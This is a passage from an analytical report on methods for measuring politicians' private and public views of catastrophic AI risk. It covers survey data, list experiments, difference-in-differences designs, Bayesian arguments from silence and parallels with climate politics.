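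AI-written text could also distort what a study finds about members' positions. Decker found that it referred to specific things less often and was more socially progressive than other text from the same party, by about 30% of the gap between the parties. He suspects this reflects the chatbots' style and the kinds of documents offices use them for. He found no sign that AI had changed the content of substantive bills. He found an error in his analysis and withdrew an early result suggesting that staff carried the habit of using AI from one office to another.

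Near-duplicate detection can reveal common drafts. Software divides each text into overlapping runs of words and compares the runs:

similarity = runs that appear in both texts / distinct runs that appear in either

In the January debate, for example, Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, which listed "financial, societal, reputational and risks to mental health". Lord Clement-Jones later asked for a definition of safety that covered "financial, societal, reputational and mental health risks", without saying where the list came from. The first phrase contains six three-word sequences and the second contains five. They share two of the nine distinct sequences, so their similarity is 2 / 9, or 0.22. Two unrelated phrases of this length would nearly always score zero.

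Compared in full, the two speeches would have a similarity score close to zero, because the shared phrase is a tiny part of each. Researchers should therefore compare short passages, then look for the same wording in briefings, press releases and campaign websites. They also need to exclude quotations from public documents and stock phrases, such as thanking a colleague for securing the debate. A match shows that two texts are related, but not which came first or whether the speakers believed what they said.

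Chatbots make this harder. An office can ask one to reword a campaign's draft until no three consecutive words match the original. Two offices with no contact may also get similar sentences from the same model. To find a reworded draft, a researcher can look for the same unusual facts or the same demands in the same order, as in Fairfax's and Goldsmith's speeches, though this takes more judgement than matching words.

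### Comparing members before and after

The most useful way to separate these influences is to compare members who were exposed to an event or briefing with similar members who weren't, both before and after. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among exposed members) − (change among unexposed members)

In a hypothetical example, a campaign briefs 60 MPs in March. Three of them had raised catastrophic AI risk in the previous six months, and 15 do so in the next six. Among 60 similar MPs who had no briefing, the number rises from three to six. News and other influences therefore probably account for about three of the 12 additional MPs the campaign could claim, which leaves an estimated effect of nine MPs, or 15% of those it briefed.

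This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the briefing. MPs who agree to meet a campaigner are probably more interested in AI than those who decline, and might respond more strongly to the next incident anyway. A better comparison group is MPs who have agreed to a meeting but haven't had it yet. If the campaign chose the order of meetings at random, the two groups should differ only by chance. Researchers can also check whether both groups were changing at the same rate before the briefings.

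Briefed MPs may also pass the argument on to colleagues in the comparison group or draw them into a debate, as Fairfax did with his question. The comparison would then understate the campaign's effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by leaving out speeches in debates that a briefed member initiated, or by comparing whole groups of colleagues that rarely work with each other.

Coxon's warning is harder to study because nearly every member of Congress could have heard it within days. Without an unexposed group, researchers would have to compare members with more and less reason to respond, such as senators who were on the ballot and those who weren't. They could also use Sanders's invitation to a private briefing on AI risks the following week, comparing members who attended with those who accepted but couldn't come, if a record of both groups exists.

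Whichever comparison they choose, researchers should use the same sources and coding rules throughout and follow the same members for at least a year. They should count remarks that reuse a campaign's wording separately, because repeating a supplied phrase once shows only that the briefing reached the member. If the member later raises the risk in their own words, in a debate unrelated to the campaign, that is much better evidence that they were persuaded.

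## Surveys and interviews with politicians

A politician who would never mention extinction in a speech might admit to worrying about it in an anonymous questionnaire, so confidential answers are the main check on the public record. This check works only if enough politicians reply, those who reply resemble those who don't, and respondents trust the researcher to keep their answers secret.

### British MPs in 2023

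YouGov surveyed 108 MPs online between 3 and 31 May 2023 for a network for people who work in AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI, while 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, and Conservative and Labour MPs were almost equally doubtful, according to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds*. Verdict reports that 69% lacked confidence in regulators, which leaves about a quarter with no clear view. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* adds that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

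Appraise's summary gives no response rate, but the 108 MPs surveyed were about a sixth of the House of Commons. If YouGov had drawn them at random, the 44% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The sample matched the make-up of the Commons, but its members may still have been more or less interested in AI than other MPs.

The survey covered jobs, fairness, the speed of AI development and uses such as financial scoring. Extinction does not appear in the published results. James Boyd-Wallis, Appraise's co-founder, complained at the time of "scaremongering" and thought too much focus on long-term fears could distract from present risks, so his group may not have considered extinction worth asking about. The results are also old. The survey took place six months after ChatGPT's release, and more than half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new to the Commons.

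### Local and state politicians in the US

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships, one before the release of ChatGPT and one after. CivicPulse, a non-profit, drew random samples and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Across both surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 53% expected AI to weaken US democracy, but 62% expected more innovation.

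The officials also said how far they agreed that the government should regulate AI. In a year, agreement rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The 25-point Republican increase has a margin of error of about eight points (there were 286 Republicans in the first survey and 296 in the second), so chance alone is a poor explanation. However, the second survey reached different people, and Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT.

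The parties differed more about what to do about AI than about the effects they expected from it. This helps explain why Mathur found such a strong party split in Congress, since her categories combined worry about AI with support for regulation. A Republican who opposes a new regulator may expect much the same harms as a Democrat who wants one.

State legislators are more closely involved in making AI law, but fewer of them answered. In December 2021 political scientists emailed 7,355 of them, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) reports that 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Given a choice between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one saying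 they would be fairly easy to address.

The survey was too small to confirm this apparent agreement between the parties. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the six-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points. The finding that 96% supported the careful management of AI is not very informative, because hardly anyone would oppose it. The parties differed clearly on more specific questions. For example, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to softer forms of oversight.

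A more recent poll had even fewer replies. On 2 March 2026 the Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll, a recurring anonymous survey, put six questions about AI to Ohio's 132 state legislators, and 40 responded. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports these answers about who should regulate AI:

| Preferred regulator | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 73% | 28% |
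| States | 7% | 40% |
| Nobody | 0% | 8% |
| Undecided | 20% | 24% |

The percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 8% of Republicans who wanted no regulation were two people. The ten Republicans who wanted states to regulate disagreed with President Trump, who was pushing for federal rules alone. They may also have expressed this disagreement publicly, since state legislators have an obvious reason to defend their own powers.

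### The politicians who don't reply

The 2% who answered Jacobson and colleagues may have cared more about AI than the 98% who didn't. Overall, 73% of respondents called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Suppose legislators who held that view were three times as likely to reply as those who didn't. If p is their true share of all legislators, then:

share among respondents = 3p / (3p + 1 − p)

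Setting this equal to 0.73 gives p = 0.47, so 73% of respondents would correspond to 47% of all legislators. The replies alone are not enough to tell whether three is the right number.

Weighting the replies by party doesn't solve the problem. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of state legislators, yet correcting for this still gives 73% because the two parties answered so similarly. Weighting can't correct for how much the legislators who didn't reply cared about AI, because researchers can't observe that.

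Non-response can also hide concern. A member who thinks AI might kill everyone, in a party that mocks the idea, has more to lose from a leak than a colleague with no strong opinion. That member might ignore the survey or give the party's answer. Members of small legislatures are easier to identify. The 7% of Ohio Democrats who wanted states to regulate AI were one person, whom colleagues might be able to identify from past conversations. Combining party with age, sex and chamber would make this even easier.

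### Staff who answer for their member

Some surveys of Congress question staff instead. Punchbowl News and the public affairs firm LSG run The Canvass, a survey of chiefs of staff, legislative directors, press secretaries and other senior aides. In a survey apparently from 2023, they asked aides how important it was to their own member that Congress prioritise legislation to mitigate the risks of AI. Punchbowl News reports that 63% said it was important (71% of Democratic aides and 55% of Republican aides). Only 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year.

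Senior aides see how a member reacts in private and may be franker than the member would be. But the member may not have told them everything, and a press secretary might repeat the office's public line out of habit. Readers can also mistake aides' answers for the members' own. For example, Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* describes what "most lawmakers" want based on a survey of their staff.

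A survey question about tariffs suggests that aides sometimes report views their members don't act on in public. In April 2025, 42% of Republican aides said their member opposed President Trump's new global tariffs, according to Punchbowl News and LSG's *The Canvass 2025* (2025). Late that month, only three of the 53 Republican senators voted to end the national emergency that was the legal basis for the tariffs. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the survey also covered the House, and a senator could dislike the tariffs without wanting to limit the president's powers. Aides may also have attributed their own opinions to their members. Even so, the gap is large enough that counting votes probably missed some private opposition.

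Other surveys ask aides for their own views. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of aides who answered a survey by CNCT's Capitol Pulse wanted a mix of federal and state rules on AI, with almost no difference between the parties. The average congressional aide is 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Aides' opinions matter because aides draft so much legislation, but those opinions are weak evidence of what elected members, who are much older, believe.

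### Asking directly about catastrophe

None of these surveys reports a question about human extinction or loss of control over AI. The closest question is in Hatz and colleagues' study, where 56% of local officials expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely and 24% didn't know. Such a war could be catastrophic, but the answers don't show how many officials worried about AI systems themselves getting out of control.

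*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The respondents included current and former officials, military officers and academics, and 87% had worked for the US government. Some had experience in Congress, but this wasn't a survey of politicians.

Respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. While 87% of respondents put this probability at 10% or higher, only one in four gave a probability of at least 10% to a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050. Many respondents must therefore have thought that AI could escape human control without causing a catastrophe, so a survey of politicians would need to ask about the two separately.

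The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe people would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% thought the actual risk was at or above their own limit. Asking both questions is useful because two politicians who put the risk at 5% may disagree about whether 5% is tolerable.

These results probably overstate how concerned officials are in general. Over 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people with little interest in AI are unlikely to finish a questionnaire with more than 70 questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are responsible for the analysis, but a sponsor's reputation can affect who agrees to take part.

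### What legislators clicked on

Politicians can also reveal their interest without answering questions. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists who later worked on the state legislator survey, ran an experiment with an AI think tank. They sent each of about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar about AI.

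The researchers recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet and who signed up for or attended the webinar. Emails with stories produced 30% more engagement than the control version (a relative increase, for example from 10% of legislators to 13%), and emails with expert information did no better than those with stories. Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical and social harms as in economic competition. Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to engage, as were those in legislatures with more staff and resources.

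Tracking clicks on emailed fact sheets measures politicians' attention without relying on public statements. Politicians don't lose votes by opening a fact sheet, and the data cover everyone who received an email, including the great majority who would ignore a survey. However, a click doesn't reveal a politician's position, because a sceptic may click on a warning about AI out of curiosity.

Some clicks may have come from assistants rather than politicians, and some email security software opens links automatically. Random assignment should spread such clicks evenly across the six versions, so they wouldn't make one version look better than another, but they could make the differences between versions look smaller than they were.

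A similar experiment could measure interest in catastrophic risk. Half the members of a legislature would receive an invitation to a briefing on loss of control over AI, and the other half would receive an otherwise identical invitation about deepfakes. The sign-ups would show which subject attracted more interest. Comparing the sign-ups with Hansard or the Congressional Record would also show whether members who had never mentioned loss of control there wanted to learn about it.

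### Reports from private meetings

Advocates and experts often hear from politicians and their staff in private. In summer 2023, when the Senate was considering AI legislation, Sen. Todd Young said, "We're visiting hundreds of people," according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington* reports that groups in such meetings were impressed by how fast lawmakers were learning.

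One advocate who held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff that year was also encouraged. He found that staff had few fixed opinions on AI and that many seemed eager to learn, and several asked whether he had draft legislation. A reader who had worked in Washington was less impressed, arguing that the offices with the least power are the easiest to meet and that many aides are good at making visitors feel heard.

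Another advocate reported that proposals to ban or pause superintelligence research tended to produce blank stares and a quick end to the meeting. Both accounts may be accurate, since an aide can be curious about a risk and lose interest as soon as a visitor proposes a drastic response. Someone who reads only the first account would expect more support for a ban than the second advocate found.

These accounts are selective because advocates choose whom to approach, some offices decline, and advocates who made no progress have less reason to write about their efforts. A campaign may also write its account to encourage donors or to avoid embarrassing the politicians it met. The meetings are private, so outsiders usually can't check what anyone said.

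Andrea Miotti, chief executive of ControlAI, told The Epoch Times that most lawmakers had not heard of superintelligence and its dangers. García Martínez, also of ControlAI, thought that most of the lawmakers she briefed were somewhat familiar with the subject. Both statements could be true if lawmakers who accept a briefing already know more than their colleagues, but neither comes from a survey that could test this.

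Interviews by researchers can avoid some of these problems because the interviewer isn't asking for a signature. Researchers can also ask follow-up questions about what a politician means by "risk". In confidential interviews, politicians sometimes admit scepticism as well as worry. For example, a senior Democrat who thought Jacob Coxon was wrong would tell a reporter so only anonymously.

Researchers who want to generalise from interviews to a whole legislature should choose members at random and report how many refused. Even a small random sample can be informative. If 20 members took part and none mentioned catastrophic AI risk when asked which dangers of AI worried them, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of all members would raise it if asked the same question. This assumes that nobody refused, which is unlikely with busy legislators.

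### List experiments

A list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive view without telling the researcher that they hold it. To find out how many legislators privately think that AI could cause human extinction, a researcher would:

1. Divide the legislators into two groups at random.
2. Show the first group four ordinary statements, for example that the voting age should be 16 or that parliament should sit for more weeks each year.
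3. Show the second group the same four statements and a fifth, "AI could cause human extinction this century."
4. Ask everyone how many statements they agree with, but not which ones.
5. Subtract the first group's average from the second group's.

If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference is 0.3, so an estimated 30% of legislators agree with the sensitive statement. A legislator who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether they agree with the sensitive statement, because any three statements could account for the answer.

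The drawback is that differences of opinion about the four ordinary statements add a lot of noise. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of s, the 95% margin of error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(s²/n + s²/n)

With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.39. The estimate of 30% would have an interval from minus 9% to 69%, which is nearly useless. If the same 100 people answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be nine points.

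Larger surveys of politicians and their staff don't help much. Punchbowl News and LSG's *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2024) had 135 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about 34 points. Even if every member of Congress took part, the margin would be about 17 points. A ten-point margin would take about 1,540 respondents, nearly three times the 535 seats in Congress. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Penta Group that was large enough, with 2,060 respondents from Congress, the administration and federal agencies, but at least 1,500 of them can't have been members of Congress.

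Researchers can reduce the noise by choosing statements so that most people who agree with the first disagree with the second, which makes the number of statements people agree with vary less. With 50 people per group, halving the standard deviation to 0.5 would halve the margin of error to about 20 percentage points, which is still wide.

The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the others, and that people count it honestly. A legislator who agrees with all five statements can't answer "five" without revealing agreement with the sensitive one. Some would say "four" to be safe, which would make the estimate too low. Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on politicians' views of catastrophic AI risk, and given these numbers, one would probably be worth running only on a much larger group, such as local officials.

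### Comparing answers with the record

No published study appears to compare the same politicians' confidential answers about AI risk with their public statements. Jacobson and colleagues come closest, because they also studied debates and votes on five AI bills that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

Colorado Republicans opposed a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI, which passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations had testified against it or asked for major changes. The next year, some of the bill's most vocal opponents supported limits on facial recognition. In the survey, conducted around the time of these votes, 70% of Republican respondents called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Someone who looked only at the insurance vote could therefore have seriously underestimated Republicans' concern. But the survey averaged only three respondents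 per state, so it can't show what Colorado's Republicans thought.

The 2019 Idaho debate shows how politicians can change their arguments for tactical reasons. Rep. Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill on software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. When other legislators objected, Chaney emphasised transparency instead and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The amended bill passed unanimously. A researcher who coded only the later speeches would record concern about secrecy and miss concern about bias, though the supporters may have been worried about both throughout.

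For Congress, one can compare party averages from hearings and surveys in 2023. Whittaker's analysis of that year's hearings found that Republicans talked more about China and Democrats more about discrimination and misinformation. In The Canvass's survey, 55% of Republican aides thought legislation to mitigate AI risks was important to their member. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since an aide might count falling behind China as a risk of AI. The survey's 16-point gap between the parties is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 16 points if the survey was about as large as the one in 2024.

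The UK data would allow a better comparison on jobs. YouGov asked MPs about AI and jobs in May 2023, and Chueri and Törnberg's collection includes speeches on AI and work from January 2023. A researcher could use both to check whether each party's MPs expressed more worry in the survey than in the chamber, although YouGov's 108 respondents and the MPs who gave speeches would mostly be different people.

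A pollster could learn more by adding to each politician's answers, with their consent, the number of times they had publicly raised catastrophic AI risk. It could then remove the names and give researchers only the combined totals, which would show what share of the respondents who had never raised the risk were privately worried about it. With 100 such respondents, the margin of error for that share would be nine or ten percentage points, far smaller than in a list experiment of the same size. The pollster could also compare the public records of members who replied with those of members who didn't. If those who replied had mentioned AI three times as often, that would be a strong sign that the survey overstated interest in it.

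## What silence on the record can and cannot show

Few politicians have said that AI could kill everyone. A sceptic might conclude that few believe it, because anyone who did would say so, just as someone who thought an asteroid was about to hit the Earth would surely mention it.

The argument from silence assumes that politicians who believe in AI risk would speak about it. Some do. Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, expects a species more intelligent than humans to appear within our lifetime, and has pointed out that the last such event "did not work out so well for the Neanderthals". But statements like his don't show how many other members agree and keep quiet.

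### When silence is evidence

A common reply to the sceptic is that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Christopher Stephens disagrees. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011), he gives the example of someone who looks for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin and finds none. Tracks are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has, so their absence makes a visit less likely. Bayes' rule gives the new probability, and for a silent politician it is:

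chance that a silent member is concerned = (share concerned × chance that a concerned member stays silent) / share of all members who are silent

Suppose that 30 of a parliament's 100 members are privately concerned about catastrophic AI risk, and that nobody voices a concern they don't have. The result depends on how often concerned members speak:

| | 20% of concerned members speak | 80% of concerned members speak |
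|---|---|---|
| Concerned, spoke | 6 | 24 |
| Concerned, silent | 24 | 6 |
| Not concerned, silent | 70 | 70 |
| Chance that a silent member is concerned | 24 / 94 = 26% | 6 / 76 = 8% |

Before checking the record, one would estimate a 30% chance that any given member is concerned about AI risk. Silence on the subject lowers that estimate only slightly, to 26%, if concerned members seldom speak about it, but to 8% if they usually do.

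Stephens adds that someone must have looked for the evidence. A poor search also weakens the inference. If a database finds only half the members who have voiced concern, the 8% in the example rises to about 20%, because many of the members it counts as silent have spoken.

Silence is worthless as evidence if we know that the record would be silent either way. Stephens imagines a friend at a cabin who covers up any bear tracks, so the snow looks the same whether or not a bear has come. Similarly, if a communications team stopped a member from ever mentioning extinction, the public record would look the same whether or not the member was concerned about it.

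Stephens's result shows which way silence should move our estimate but not how far. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, likewise conclude that some arguments of this kind are legitimate in form but weak. The sceptic's argument about politicians could be weak or strong, depending on how often worried members speak.

What silence shows also depends on what a politician would like to say. According to *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, people who want an audience to believe something but have to be accurate often stay silent, so their silence suggests that they don't believe it themselves. This applies better to reassurances about AI than to warnings, because most politicians have no wish to announce that everyone might die. A minister who is trying to attract investment, however, would probably like to tell voters that AI will never escape human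 control. If the minister never says so, doubt is one possible reason.

### How often worried members speak

If nobody voices concern insincerely, one can estimate how often concerned members speak from two totals:

chance that a concerned member speaks = share who have voiced concern / share who are concerned

If a confidential survey found that 30% of members were concerned, and 6% of all members had said so publicly, the chance that a concerned member had spoken publicly would be 20%. No published survey of politicians gives the share who are concerned about catastrophic AI risk.

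Another approach is to start with politicians whose concern is known from other evidence. A researcher could count how many of the UK parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement had raised the risk in Hansard before they signed. This would probably overstate how often concerned politicians raise the risk, because people who are willing to sign a public statement are also more willing to speak. The researcher could also ask retired politicians what they believed while in office, though some may remember being more worried than they were.

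The chance also depends on how many opportunities a member has had. Suppose a concerned member has a 5% chance of mentioning catastrophic risk in each speech about AI. After 10 speeches the chance of at least one mention is 40%, and after 50 it is 92%. If 30% of members are concerned, the chance that a member who has never mentioned the risk is concerned would be:

- 30% for a member who has made no speeches about AI
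- 20% for a member who has made 10
- 3% for a member who has made 50

Silence about AI risk is therefore much better evidence of a lack of concern when a member talks about AI every week than when they never mention it. But this calculation assumes that members decide separately in each speech whether to raise the risk, and a member who thinks the subject is bad for their career may avoid it every time. If half of the concerned members did so, the 3% would rise to 19%.

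### Reasons for saying nothing

Each reason for silence might leave different traces:

| Reason for silence | What a researcher could look for |
|---|---|
| The member hasn't come across the argument | No remarks about advanced AI anywhere, and basic questions at a first briefing |
| The member has considered the argument and rejects it | Many remarks about AI's other effects, and a clear "no" in an anonymous survey |
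| The member is unsure | Questions to experts and support for more research |
| The member has no relevant committee seat or speaking time | Posts, letters or written questions about the risk |
| Party discipline | Silence across a whole party, except for rebels and members who are retiring |
| Fear of ridicule | Support for safety measures on other grounds, and a preference for joint letters |
| Fear of losing donors | Remarks that stop after a donation or start once the member no longer needs to raise money |
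| A preference for private influence | Meetings, letters to ministers or draft amendments that become public later |

Some of these traces are ambiguous. In 2014 John Boehner, then the Republican Speaker of the US House, told reporters that he wasn't qualified to debate the science of climate change, according to Bloomberg BNA's *Many Republicans Privately Support Action On Climate, Despite Public Statements* (2014). He may have been unsure, or he may have been avoiding the question.

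Politicians' reasons for silence are better documented for climate change than for AI. Willis (2018), in *Building the political mandate for climate action*, analysed speeches and interviewed 23 current and former UK MPs. One MP worked on energy policy without mentioning climate change or carbon because the subject was "toxic" in their party. Another supported a sustainable transport scheme but left out carbon emissions, expecting colleagues to roll their eyes. Willis calls this a "surrogate claim". A politician worried about losing control of AI could similarly campaign for stronger cybersecurity rules without ever mentioning extinction, and a keyword search would miss that worry.

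Other MPs spoke about climate change and thought doing so had hurt them. One campaigner said colleagues saw him as a "freak". MPs also have to deal with many other subjects, and one interviewee listed education, contaminated blood and murders in the constituency among them. Voters hardly ever asked about climate change, so staying silent did MPs little harm.

A former minister gave a reason for silence that isn't in the table. He said he and his colleagues found the implications of climate change so frightening that it was easier to be optimistic. This is a problem for the comparison with an asteroid, because people can accept a terrible prediction and still avoid thinking or talking about it.

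### Preference falsification

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that revolutions surprise so many people because those who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private belief because of social or political pressure. A minor event can make the opposition look slightly stronger, which encourages more people to join it, and support for the government can then collapse. Even revolutionaries may not foresee the collapse. Kuran recalls in the online magazine Persuasion that Lenin told an audience weeks before the February Revolution of 1917 that he would never see the great revolution.

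An invented example shows how this could happen in a parliament. Ten members are all worried about AI, but only one is willing to speak first. Two others will each speak once two colleagues have, and the remaining seven are waiting for three, four, five and so on up to nine colleagues. At first, only one member speaks. Then one of the two who were waiting for two colleagues decides that one is enough. That makes two speakers, which is enough for the next member, and soon all ten have spoken. The count has risen from one to ten because one member became slightly more willing to speak.

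The weakness of this theory is that hidden concern is hard to identify in advance. Before the change, nine members who are hiding their worry look the same as nine who aren't worried. Even after a surge like the one in Congress in September 2026, members may have been concerned all along, or they may have just learned something new.

The risks also differ, since a critic of a dictatorship may go to prison, whereas an MP who talks about extinction mostly risks mockery and missing out on promotion. Preference falsification in the strict sense would require a member to dismiss the danger publicly while privately fearing it, and a member who says nothing hasn't expressed a false view.

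### Misjudging what colleagues think

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately share a view but each wrongly believes that few others do. The psychologist Floyd Allport and his students introduced the term around 1930. *The Spiral of Silence* (Noelle-Neumann, 1974) quotes an earlier description of something similar by the historian Alexis de Tocqueville. He wrote that people in eighteenth-century France who were still religious feared that they were the only ones, so they went along with the general contempt for religion.

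There is a hint of this with AI in the UK, where some staffers and MPs wrongly predicted that nobody would sign ControlAI's statement on extinction. They had underestimated their colleagues' willingness to sign, though the campaign may also have persuaded some of them afterwards.

People can also overestimate how many others agree with them. In a January 1971 survey that Noelle-Neumann reports, West Germans were about evenly divided over whether to recognise East Germany. Among supporters, 49% thought that most people agreed with them and only 19% thought that most people were on the other side. Among opponents, the figures were 57% and 8%. So we cannot assume that politicians worried about AI risk feel alone.

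The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann developed the theory of the spiral of silence to explain how one opinion comes to dominate. She argued that most people fear isolation, so they try to work out which opinions are gaining ground. They speak more when they think their side is winning and less when they think it is losing. This makes the losing side look even weaker, and more of its supporters fall silent. She thought politicians had another reason to conform, because they could lose popular support.

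To test the theory, her institute asked people to imagine a long train journey and say whether they would discuss a controversial subject with other passengers. In August 1972, the subject was socialism, and the respondents were people who expected it to establish itself in West Germany. Of the 229 who welcomed this, 53% were willing to discuss it, compared with 28% of the 388 who saw it as a danger. The gap remained when she looked separately at people with and without an interest in politics. Someone listening only to the conversations on the train would have heard from slightly more supporters than opponents, even though there were more opponents.

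Noelle-Neumann's surveys also found exceptions. Supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss were clearly in the minority but at least as willing to speak as his opponents. She concluded that a long struggle can reduce a minority to a "hard core" of people who won't conform. *A Spiral of Silence for Some* (Matthes, Rios Morrison and Schemer, 2010) connects this exception to how certain people are of their views. If the same applies to politicians, the few who raise the risk of extinction year after year may be unusually certain, and their statements would then be poor evidence of what their quieter colleagues think.

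According to AURA Lab, critics say the spiral of silence theory relies too heavily on one motive, the fear of isolation. The measured effect is small. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and whether they expressed it. That accounts for about 1% of the variation in who speaks. The correlation was 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues they experience directly. Parliamentary colleagues also see one another often, almost daily, but nobody has experienced human extinction. It is also possible that neither figure applies to politicians, because they speak in public for a living.

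### Private and public views on climate change

Climate change offers two comparisons between what politicians say publicly and privately, and they point in different directions.

In the UK, Willis found that climate change rarely came up in parliamentary debate, yet the vast majority of MPs accepted the science. Some were concerned but deliberately kept quiet. Her study is good evidence that this happens, but 23 interviews can't show how common it is. Green Alliance, a think tank that campaigns for environmental action, helped carry out the research and published the report, so MPs who cared about the climate may have been more willing to take part.

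MPs may have judged their colleagues correctly. In an account that Willis combines from three interviews, an MP she calls David thinks that most MPs expect climate change to be catastrophic, but that speaking out about it is a "career limiting move". If one interviewee held both opinions, that MP felt isolated for campaigning, not for believing the science. An informative survey on AI would therefore ask members both what their colleagues believe and how they would react to a speech about extinction. Westlake and Willis (2023), in *Sustaining the political mandate for climate action*, later asked MPs how their colleagues viewed climate change.

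By 2023 the silence had largely ended. *From stealth to pragmatism* (Westlake and Willis, 2025) found that climate change had become a mainstream subject and that most MPs now openly supported action in general terms. The study interviewed 15 MPs, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster research shows UK politicians shifting from 'stealth' to 'pragmatism'*. If most MPs already accepted the science in 2018, a count of speeches expressing concern would have greatly exaggerated how much their beliefs changed between the two studies. Some MPs may still have become more worried, since the period included mass protests and extreme weather.

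In the US, several former members of Congress and former aides told Bloomberg BNA in 2014 that many Republicans privately accepted climate science but feared a primary challenge. Rep. Bob Inglis had lost his primary in 2010 after saying that climate change was real and calling for a carbon tax. David Goldston, speaking for an environmental group, said it was "very comforting for people to think that these people are pretending" but that it was not true.

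The evidence for hidden acceptance was mostly second-hand. Chris Miller, a former adviser to the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that Republicans were "all too scared of speaking the truth", but also that he'd had few or no honest private conversations with them about it. He was inferring their beliefs from their silence, as sceptics do when they conclude that politicians who don't mention AI risk don't believe in it.

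Reporters who asked lawmakers directly didn't learn much more. Discover describes an attempt over several weeks to interview Republicans about climate change, but most refused. Axios' *What Republicans are getting wrong about climate change* reported that most of those who wouldn't publicly acknowledge the problem did so privately, but gave no count.

An anonymous poll is a better check, and one by the magazine National Journal found no hidden majority. It asked members of Congress whether it had been "proven beyond a reasonable doubt" that the Earth was warming because of man-made pollution. In 2008, 26% of 39 Republicans said yes, compared with 95% of 39 Democrats, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Survey* reports. Even fewer Republicans said yes in earlier rounds, 8 of 35 in 2006 and 4 of 31 in 2007. In *The perils of small sample sizes*, Nyhan warned that chance could explain the drop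 from 2006 to 2007 and that respondents might not be typical. Even so, if the 39 Republicans in 2008 had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 14 percentage points, so the share saying yes would still have been well under half.

The poll doesn't settle the disagreement between Goldston and the others. Someone could think that humans were probably warming the planet and still say that it hadn't been proven beyond a reasonable doubt. One of the two Democrats who answered no added that there should be no doubt about the need for "a man-made solution". The Monitor nevertheless called the Republicans who said no "climate deniers" in its headline. The poll also came before 2010, when, according to most of Bloomberg BNA's sources, Republicans became much more reluctant to speak. In 2008 their presidential candidate, John McCain, was campaigning for limits on emissions,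 so they had less reason to hide their views.

Together, these studies show that some politicians hide their concern, and that politicians who sound unconcerned are often unconcerned. They don't provide a rate of hidden concern that one could apply to AI.

### When politicians sound more worried than they are

Politicians can also exaggerate their concern, for example to please voters. Rep. Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, told NOTUS that members can't easily call themselves pro-business if many people in their district are losing their jobs. Members in that position have reason to criticise AI whether or not it worries them.

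Politicians may also talk about AI risk to attack an opponent. Brian Chen, of the research institute Data & Society, told NOTUS that technology companies had attached themselves so visibly to the Trump administration that they made "very easy enemies" for Democrats. A Republican could similarly talk about the dangers of AI mainly to criticise China. Such motives don't show that a warning is insincere, because people also attack opponents over things that worry them.

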